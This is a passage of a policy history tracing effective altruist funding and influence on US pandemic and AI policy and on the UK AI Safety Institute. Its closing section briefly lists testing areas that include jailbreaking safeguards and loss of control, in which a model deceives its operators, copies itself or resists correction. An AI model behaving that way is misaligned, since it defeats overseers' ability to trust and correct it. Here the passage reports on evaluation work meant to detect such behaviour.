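| March 2022 | Biden's budget request for 2023 | $88.2 billion over five years |
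| December 2022 | Year-end spending law | No major new funding |
| March 2023 | Biden's budget request for 2024 | $20 billion over five years |

Only $3 billion of the $10 billion was for laboratories, vaccines and treatments, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. The other $7 billion was for general public health work, such as hiring staff and replacing old computer systems. The Senate never passed the bill. The White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022) asked for more than the original plan had, and Congress ignored that too. The spending law of December 2022 created a pandemic office in the White House and provided $175 million for disease surveillance. *Omnibus Bill Throws More Money at CDC, Does Not Reform It*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, objected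 that the law duplicated what agencies already did. Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022) found no major new money for preparedness in the law. By March 2023 the administration had cut its own request by more than three quarters, according to Government Executive's *Coronavirus Roundup* (2023).

The quiet strategy seems to have been partly to blame. Democratic leaders had to cut $3.5 trillion of proposals to $1.75 trillion, and they looked for items they could drop without upsetting anyone. Harris pointed out at the time that a measure with no popular constituency is the first to go, whereas cutting a benefit for pensioners would bring protests from their lobby. Gabe Bankman-Fried reportedly told a conference of effective altruists the next year that when the leaders asked members for their top three priorities, hardly any named pandemics. A public campaign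 might also have failed. Several left-wing organisers told Harris that they had struggled to mobilise anybody around Covid-19, even for expanding health care.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress was more willing to ask for a study. Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, co-sponsored it. A Senate committee approved the bill by voice vote in August, and it became law on 23 December as part of the annual defence bill.

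The Act defines existential risk more narrowly than Toby Ord does, since he includes the loss of humanity's potential. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the Act's definition as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale.

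The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) describes what the committee's version of the bill would require. The president would set up a committee of agencies within 90 days and report to Congress on the risks within a year, then every ten years. The government would write a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, assuming that several kinds of infrastructure had failed at once. The Department of Homeland Security would test the strategy in a national exercise, and the president would recommend any new powers it required.

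The final law kept the assessment but put the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of coordinating it. The Congressional Record (2022) shows that when a senator offered the text as an amendment to the defence bill in October, the section headings still included the strategy and the exercise but no longer the new committee. The U.S. Code (2022) names the officials who must take part in the assessment, including the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

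In *Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States*, a post on the movement's forum, JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues (2023) welcomed the Act as the first time a nation had undertaken a detailed analysis of these risks. This is a little generous, since Britain had been assessing national risks for years, though it neglected the most extreme ones. On the grades of influence, the Act is a success in wording because it put "existential risk" into American law. But it cost almost nothing and imposed no obligations on companies or states, which may be why it passed so easily.

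The movement's part in the Act is hard to establish. In giving its reasons, the Senate committee cited the Global Challenges Foundation on dangers from nuclear weapons to supervolcanoes and the National Intelligence Council on technologies that create existential risks. Neither citation points to a proposal from CSET or Open Philanthropy.

The link is clearer in how the government carried out the law. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for it, and RAND's president by then was Matheny. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* came out in October 2024, 22 months after the Act, and covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden changes in the climate, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND had been doing similar work for the government since long before Matheny arrived, so his presence is weak evidence that effective altruists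 influenced the result. According to a notice in the document, its results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy, so a warning in it that AI might destroy civilisation would not oblige an agency to act.

### Election money and the Flynn campaign

Sam Bankman-Fried was also one of the largest donors in the 2022 elections, with about $40 million in publicly reported contributions, mostly to Democrats. His political action committee, Protect Our Future, supported candidates who promised to take pandemics seriously.

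Carrick Flynn, the co-author of the 2020 chip proposal, ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new sixth congressional district. He had grown up in Oregon and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* called him the movement's first political candidate and put the committee's support for him at $11 million. The Democratic leadership's spending group for House races also ran ads for Flynn, which angered his rivals.

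Voters did not take to Flynn. He had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, and few local people had met him, but he was suddenly on television constantly. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", and another thought he was a Russian bot. His platform emphasised economic growth and preparing for disasters. Andrea Salinas, an experienced state legislator, promised stronger gun laws and better protection for workers, and won in May 2022 with about 37 per cent of the vote. Flynn came second with about 18 per cent, or roughly 13,000 votes, after the committee had spent over $800 per vote.

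There was some logic to the bet, since primaries attract few voters, a member of Congress can serve for decades, and nobody in the House had preventing the next pandemic as their main interest. But its backers were wrong to assume that advertising could substitute for a local reputation. Beyond a certain point the advertisements probably did harm, because their volume made people suspicious. The spending also contradicted what Bankman-Fried had told Harris eight months earlier about keeping pandemics out of politics. By the summer, many Oregonians who had never thought about biosecurity before associated it with a cryptocurrency billionaire.

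### The collapse of FTX

FTX held its customers' money and cryptocurrency while they traded. Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also controlled, had secretly taken billions of dollars of those deposits. In early November 2022 a leaked balance sheet showed that much of Alameda's apparent wealth was a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. A year later a jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors said he had used customers' money for more than $100 million in political contributions.

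The FTX Future Fund, his longtermist foundation, had made 262 grants and investments by June 2022, and he had talked of giving away up to $1 billion that year. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. How badly this hurt depended on who else was paying:

- Guarding Against Pandemics lost the donor who had created it, and Gabe Bankman-Fried stepped down.
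- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had received more than $15 million that year from the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy together, so only part of its money came from FTX.
- Individual researchers had grants too, among them academics at Brown and Cornell and a group working on the law of AI and biosecurity.
- Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022.
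- CSET depended on Open Philanthropy rather than FTX, and its latest grant ran until 2024.

The collapse hurt the movement's reputation more than its finances. Bankman-Fried was the best-known example of earning to give, and said he had founded FTX to give away 99 per cent of what he made. Critics could now say that a philosophy of maximising good had encouraged him to gamble with other people's savings. Politicians who had taken his donations hurried to give the money to charity. Whether the movement also lost access to officials is harder to measure, because an aide who decides not to return a lobbyist's call leaves no record.

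### After the bankruptcy

The collapse of FTX arguably ended the movement's prospects in electoral politics, at least for a few years. Its largest campaign donor was facing prison, its only prominent candidate had lost, and any politician who accepted similar money would have had to explain why. People worried about AI did not put large sums into campaigns again until the 2026 elections.

The case is much weaker for policy in general. Biden signed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act six weeks after the bankruptcy, and his administration tightened the chip controls in October 2023. Open Philanthropy also kept funding policy work. *Governing for the Future, Paying in the Present*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, reports that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15 million in 2023 and has paid over a dozen fellows to work on AI in Congress, the federal government and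 think tanks. Also in 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI, and Britain held an international summit on the dangers of AI.

The scandal may still have harmed the movement. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX went bankrupt, and officials who suddenly needed advice on AI had few places to get it. They might have listened even more readily to people with no connection to Bankman-Fried, and some of the later hostility to the movement drew on his crimes.

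Congress had already turned down the pandemic funding in 2021, when Bankman-Fried was still rich and admired, so the collapse of FTX cannot explain that failure either. The bankruptcy did remove one of the few lobbies devoted to pandemics, just as memories of Covid-19 were fading. Attention to AI did not fade in the same way in 2023, because companies kept releasing new models that legislators could try themselves.

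## Fellowships, RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

After ChatGPT came out, members of Congress had to form opinions on AI, but few employed anyone who understood it. Senator Ted Cruz said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, quotes the remark and adds that less than 1 per cent of AI PhD graduates enter government. Offices short of specialists have long borrowed them from universities, companies and scientific societies, which keep paying their salaries. Open Philanthropy began funding such placements in AI and biotechnology in 2022. The next year it also became a major donor to RAND, where Jason Matheny was by then president.

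### How an outside body can pay a government worker

The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon) is a nonprofit that trains specialists in new technologies, helps them find temporary jobs in government or think tanks, and pays them while they are there. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the steps for people starting in 2027:

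1. Applicants answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well but don't need any experience of policy.
2. From January to March the successful ones take a part-time online course on how the federal government works and how to write for it. It ends with a weekend of meetings in Washington.
3. In April and May they approach the offices that interest them. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and the office decides whether to take them.
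4. They usually start work in the summer. Horizon pays them and the host directs what they do. A term lasts a year, with the possibility of a second, or six months for junior fellows, who can work only in think tanks.

Horizon's base salary is $130,000 for fellows, $78,000 for junior fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade, plus $17,000 towards benefits. In 2023 most fellows got $105,000 and juniors $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, told the Chronicle that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

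The legal basis for a placement depends on the host. Federal agencies can use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, under which the agency and the lending organization agree on who pays. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Ben Buchanan, whereas Horizon pays its fellows from its own funds. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) cites the same act for fellows in Congress, but the House and Senate have their own rules.

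In 1977 the House banned private money for official work, and its ethics committee soon extended the ban to free labour. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) allows an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members may choose their fellows, but they may not raise money for the programme that supplies them or give a fellow work that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company keeps paying a scientist while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

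The Senate has a similar test and requires more disclosure. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021), an office must file a report when a fellow arrives, every three months after that, and when the fellow leaves. The House has no equivalent and so no way of tracking who pays its fellows, according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog. The Senate's records are also incomplete. Of the 442 forms from 2016 to 2018 that POGO examined, about 14 per cent did not name the source of the fellow's pay.

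These rules work better for a drug company than for a foundation, because it is easy to see which bills would raise a drug company's profits. A Horizon fellow who helps write a bill on AI safety brings Horizon no money, but the bill may be what Horizon's largest donor hoped for. The disclosure rule has the same weakness, because a Senate form that names Horizon as the payer does not have to name Horizon's donors.

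### Horizon's money and placements

Zwetsloot studied political science and was a contractor at OpenAI for a few months before he joined the team that launched CSET. He helped with recruitment there and found it risky to hire engineers who had never worked in policy. Few programmes could train them. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship, which Zwetsloot ran until he could set up a separate organisation.

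Horizon's start-up grant was $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. In 2024 Horizon got $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both manage charitable accounts for donors they need not name, so outsiders cannot tell how much Horizon still depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies.

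Horizon's published totals are mostly cumulative. Founders Pledge counted more than 50 placements when Antony Blinken was still secretary of state, so the figure is from January 2025 or earlier. By January 2026 the total was over 80, or about 20 for each year since 2022, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Horizon was then training and placing 35 more, its largest class. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed* gives a higher figure of 150, but the Horizon statement it relies on covers people who changed careers through any Horizon programme, including those who never held a fellowship.

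Fellows have to find permanent work when their term ends, and many get an offer from their host. Everyone who had finished by the time of the Founders Pledge evaluation had stayed in policy or public service. According to the 2026 call for applications, over 90 per cent do so. These rates are high, but "policy" includes think tanks, and Horizon selects people who want this kind of career. A fairer test would compare fellows with the applicants Horizon nearly accepted. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge still thought it too early to judge the effect on their careers.

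### Fellowships paid for by companies and scientific societies

Several organisations were already placing fellows in Congress when Horizon began. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists there, is on its sixteenth class. Its *Where They're Serving* (2026) announces 15 fellows, fewer than half of Horizon's number for the same year. Its *How to host a fellow* explains that it won't send fellows to the same office two years in a row, because ethics rules forbid using them in place of regular staff. The American Political Science Association also runs a congressional programme, and its *Fellowship FAQs* lists outside sponsors of its fellows, including the Asia Foundation and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

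Companies can lend employees to Congress or fund another organisation's programme. POGO criticises the first practice in *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. In December 2023 Politico reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, was placing six AI fellows in the Senate with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The executive branch has had similar arrangements. Winters (2022) recounts in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of a White House science office employee who later became the office's chief of staff.

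An employee on loan from a company has a reason to protect it, since they expect to go back. Horizon's fellows have no such employer to return to, so the usual conflict of interest is weaker. But Horizon concentrates on AI and biotechnology, the two fields that most worried its first donor, whereas a scientific society usually covers many subjects and answers to a large membership.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

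Open Philanthropy had known Matheny since funding CSET. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* says that Open Philanthropy admired his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House and thought RAND could use the money very effectively.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training in technology policy; a research fund on emerging technology and security |
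| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and the research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, the research fund, the graduate school and the China centre |
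| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

These gifts to RAND total $42 million. The two from 2023, Open Philanthropy's April gift and the one described in its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), total $16 million, slightly more than the $15 million in some press reports. Open Philanthropy also recorded the gift to the Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) covers the May 2025 gift. The last gift, which is the second largest, is listed in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. It pays for RAND's work with METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, as RAND's *Canary* explains.

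Matheny could spend the first six gifts at his own discretion. RAND earns most of its income from government contracts, where the client chooses the question, so a few million dollars with no client give its president unusual freedom to start new work. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* lists $50 million in private grants to RAND from 39 funders between 2020 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $39.3 million of that, nearly four-fifths, all in 2023 and 2024. The gifts in the table for those two years total $29.5 million, so Good Ventures must have made others worth about $10 million, perhaps for subjects other than AI.

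### The reporting rule in the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4 directed the Commerce Department to require companies that were training, or planning to train, a "dual-use foundation model" to report their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. The term meant a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health and safety, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

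Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used a compute threshold until the department could work out a better definition. The rule covered general models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because these models are usually much smaller and officials worried that they could help someone design a dangerous virus. Owners also had to report very large computing clusters.

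A company can estimate the number with a simple rule:

operations = 6 × parameters × training words (tokens)

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words that it processes. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

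6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is a little over a third of the general threshold, so the company would not have to report. It would cross the line if it trained the same model on about 42 trillion tokens. (Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active parameters count.)

The threshold lets a company know before training whether the rule applies. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as researchers find ways to build better models with less computing power. No publicly known model had passed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. The European Union later set a lower threshold.

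The rule required companies to give the government information, but it did not require a licence, and failing a safety test did not by itself block a release. The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring the reports. The Commerce Department proposed detailed regulations that September but had not finished them when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

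### RAND's part in the order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to write the order. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about the report in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He repeated Politico's finding that a senior information scientist at RAND and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. He also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's centre on technology and security, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

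Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Politico first reported the remark. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that its job is to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND said it had contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. It later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. That may well be true, since Matheny could have been describing his staff's work at the meeting.

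Both sides agree that RAND recommended parts of the order, but they disagree about how much of it. The match with Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence than it looks, because he testified only 41 days before Biden signed, when a long order must already have been well advanced. If RAND's staff were helping with it by then, the testimony and the order may have drawn on the same work. Cruz's letter is also partly campaign material. He wrote it two months before an election, and in it he treats safety testing as a scheme to censor Americans and wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies".

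RAND's role in the 2023 executive order is the best-documented case in Washington of people with the movement's funding affecting the wording of a rule. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" by acting as the "initial recommender" of key provisions rather than helping the administration with its own priorities (quoted in Liberty Nation, a conservative site). The distinction is a good one but hard to apply here, because the White House had its own reasons to act and had already persuaded leading AI companies to promise safety tests in July 2023. Some kind of reporting rule was likely without RAND. RAND could have made the most difference to the rule's design, but it is unclear from the available accounts who chose the 10²⁶ and 10²³ thresholds.

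Matheny's other post is more troubling than the grants. According to VentureBeat, he was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, until the end of 2023. RAND's staff were advising on rules for frontier AI while their president helped govern one of the few companies the rules would cover. Nobody has shown that this changed the order, but to avoid suspicion, RAND should have asked him to choose between the two roles sooner.

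### Politico's investigations and the replies

In an October 2023 investigation, Politico's Brendan Bordelon named many of the offices where Open Philanthropy's AI fellows were working. According to Lazzaro's summary, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just unveiled a plan to license AI models, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

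Critics told Politico that this network was drawing Washington's attention to speculative disasters and away from harms that AI was already doing, such as discrimination. They also thought the licensing system it favoured would benefit the largest companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that only a few firms could cope with licensing, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". The New American reprinted this passage in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*.

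Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that the funder had no say in screening, training or placing fellows. He also argued, contrary to Raji, that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies that were already rich, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not start-ups. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions and that its relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start. He added that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of them.

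Whether Raji or Levine is right depends on the details of the rule. A licence that every developer of a "risky" model needed would favour firms with large legal departments. The rule in the executive order was much closer to what Levine described. A start-up whose model used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations had nothing to report, and a company with the money to exceed that threshold could also afford the paperwork. Raji's objection applied more to Blumenthal's licensing plan, which never became law.

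The charge about present harms is harder to judge, because attention is limited and nobody tracks where it goes. The order had long sections on civil rights, privacy, workers and consumers, so concern about catastrophe did not push those subjects out of the most important AI document of that year. The fellows' work was also more varied than the critics implied. Zwetsloot, who naturally chose reassuring examples, said that some were examining how to audit AI tools for equity and that one had helped to run the government's free Covid-19 test and mask programme.

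VentureBeat's interviews in early 2024 found disagreement inside RAND as well. Marek Posard, a sociologist there, said neither effective altruism nor the opposing movement to speed up AI was "particularly helpful" to policymakers, who already had real problems to deal with. He also said RAND valued diverse opinions and was not set up to let anyone push an ideology. Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Defense Department, rejected the idea that effective altruists had duped anyone. He said officials had been working on the risks of AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles".

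In December 2023 the leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, made a more specific complaint in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had to develop safety guidelines under the order. The institute was planning to fund AI safety research at outside organisations, reportedly including RAND. The committee objected that the money had not been open to competition, and that too much AI safety research lacked rigour and mainly cited itself. This was a fair point about public money, whoever received it. The letter also suggests a limit to what fellows can do for their funders, since Politico had found one working for the same committee two months earlier.

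### Horizon's fellows and export controls

The Washington Examiner reported on Horizon again in 2025, when Trump was back in the White House and Republicans controlled Congress. It counted nine Horizon fellows who had been placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, and think tanks ranging from RAND to the conservative Heritage Foundation.

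The Examiner concentrated on chip exports, which many effective altruists want strictly controlled. One fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both then received offers to stay in government. A third worked for Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While the fellow was there, the offices of Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, jointly wrote letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill.

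Tim Stretton of POGO told the newspaper that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write laws about itself. His description fits the companies' own programmes better than it fits Horizon, whose largest known backer is a foundation. The chip bill was also bad for Nvidia. However, Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic, which supports export controls. Horizon repeated that it does not screen applicants for their opinions and that hosts direct the fellows' work. A person close to the institute said the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

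Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks was a well-known critic of China before the fellow arrived and might have introduced the bill anyway. But a senator's staff can write only a limited number of technical bills, and an extra specialist whom the office does not have to pay makes it easier to write another.

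## The British AI summit and the AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2023, the British government's policy was to leave AI largely to existing regulators. That November, it opened the first state institute for testing the most capable AI models. The government hired its own AI specialists, whereas Washington borrowed many of its specialists from outside bodies.

### From a light approach to a safety taskforce

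*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out the original policy. Ministers presented it to Parliament on 29 March, four months after the release of ChatGPT. Existing regulators would apply a few general principles to AI in their own fields, with no new regulator or law for the time being. In April ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Besides working on safety, it was meant to find uses for AI in public services and build up Britain's own abilities in the field.

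The emphasis soon changed. In May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". The taskforce already existed, so the newspaper slightly overstates the meeting's role when it traces the institute to it. But the meeting may well have changed what Sunak wanted the taskforce to do.

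Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google that month so that he could speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May he, Yoshua Bengio and the three company heads were among hundreds of people who signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About a week later Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. A commentator on Inforrm, a media law blog, wrote that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" a prime minister known for liking technology.

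In June Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and in April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging governments to slow the race towards "God-like AI". The government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that he would have an initial £100 million, report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and work with the same freedom as the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Hogarth had also been an early backer of Anthropic. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his stake after joining the taskforce, when the company was worth about $4 billion. By May 2026 its value was approaching $900 billion.

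When Hogarth arrived, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had over 50 years of such experience between them. It added the word "frontier" to its name in the same report. Hogarth wrote in his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, that by October the research team had tripled in size and its combined experience had reached 150 years.

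### The Bletchley summit

The summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Its strongest passage said that powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", which Ilott and Leung later quoted in *Our First Year* to sum up the meeting. The declaration also covered bias, privacy and disinformation. It did not mention extinction and imposed no duties, which helps to explain why so many governments could accept it.

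The countries also agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, with Bengio in charge. More than 100 experts wrote it, with advice from a panel that over 30 governments nominated.

Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute a week earlier, on 26 October, as the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). The institute, a permanent organisation, took over the taskforce's research team when it opened on 2 November. Research had been one of the taskforce's three jobs in April, and the other two, on public services and British capabilities, stayed in Donelan's department.

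### Politico Europe's account

Seven weeks before the summit, Laurie Clarke's Politico Europe article *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* connected the government's new concern about catastrophe to advisers with ties to effective altruism. Cruder versions of the argument followed. In December 2023, spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster", with money from Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried.

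The taskforce's report of 7 September contains some of the best evidence for Clarke's account. It lists five places where the taskforce's new researchers had worked. Three of them, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had received grants from Open Philanthropy. The others were DeepMind and Microsoft. The taskforce also named six partner organisations, and Open Philanthropy had funded at least four of them: Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, RAND, and the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team was to assess risks before the summit. The contact at RAND was Jeff Alstott, whose staff were advising the White House at about the same time.

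This is a high proportion for a movement of a few thousand people. But the report does not give the number of recruits from each place, so readers cannot calculate the share of staff, and a researcher may join a centre without sharing its donors' philosophy. Several of the most important people came from elsewhere, including Yarin Gal, the research director, who was a machine learning professor at Oxford, and Oliver Ilott, the director, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office. Three of the advisory board's seven members were national security officials, including the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The others were Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford and a leading family doctor.

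The institute's mix of staff and partners broadened as it grew. techUK's *First progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists commercial firms such as Faculty, Advai and Gryphon Scientific among the partners. By 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ. Jade Leung, a co-founder of GovAI who became chief technology officer in 2024, was the institute's best-known official with a background in the effective altruist movement's research centres.

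### Other reasons for the change

Ministers themselves said they were responding to ChatGPT. In her foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Donelan called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She acknowledged that some of the risks of AI were "contentious and polarising" and wanted the institute to make the discussion less philosophical and more empirical.

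The government also wanted Britain to have a role in AI. In the institute's founding paper, it promised to make the country a global hub for safety research and predicted that people would adopt AI faster if it were safer. Britain had little hope of matching American or Chinese spending on AI models, but a hundred good researchers could make it a leader in testing them.

The companies had their own interests. Warning that a product could be enormously powerful is also good advertising for it, and a government that depends on a company's cooperation may be slow to regulate it. A committee of the UK Parliament later expressed concern when Clifford, who had been Sunak's joint representative for the summit, took a global lobbying role. However, the company heads had asked Sunak to take a danger seriously that could have led to strict controls on their products, and by the summit they had promised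 his testers access to their systems.

These explanations overlap with Clarke's. The Center for AI Safety, funded by Open Philanthropy, organised the scientists' statement on extinction. Some of Anthropic's early staff and funders came from the effective altruism movement. Effective altruist ideas had also reached Downing Street before ChatGPT's release. Tiratelli notes that Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser, called himself an "advocate" of effective altruism in 2016.

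The summit's timing was probably due to ChatGPT and the company heads, because British researchers had been warning about AI for years without getting a summit. The movement seems to have had more influence on what the government did next. Donors had spent most of a decade paying people to study how advanced AI might deceive its operators or escape their control, and few others with that experience were available in the summer of 2023. Without these researchers, Sunak might still have held a summit, but it could easily have been about jobs, disinformation or investment.

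### How the institute tests models

The institute gets models by asking for them. Developers give its staff access, often before release, under voluntary agreements. The founding paper set out four areas for the tests:

- **Misuse.** Could the model help somebody carry out a cyber-attack or make a chemical or biological weapon?
- **Effects on society**, such as manipulation, discrimination and damage to democracy.
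- **Safeguards.** How hard is it to make the model do what its developer has forbidden?
- **Loss of control**, meaning that a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists correction.

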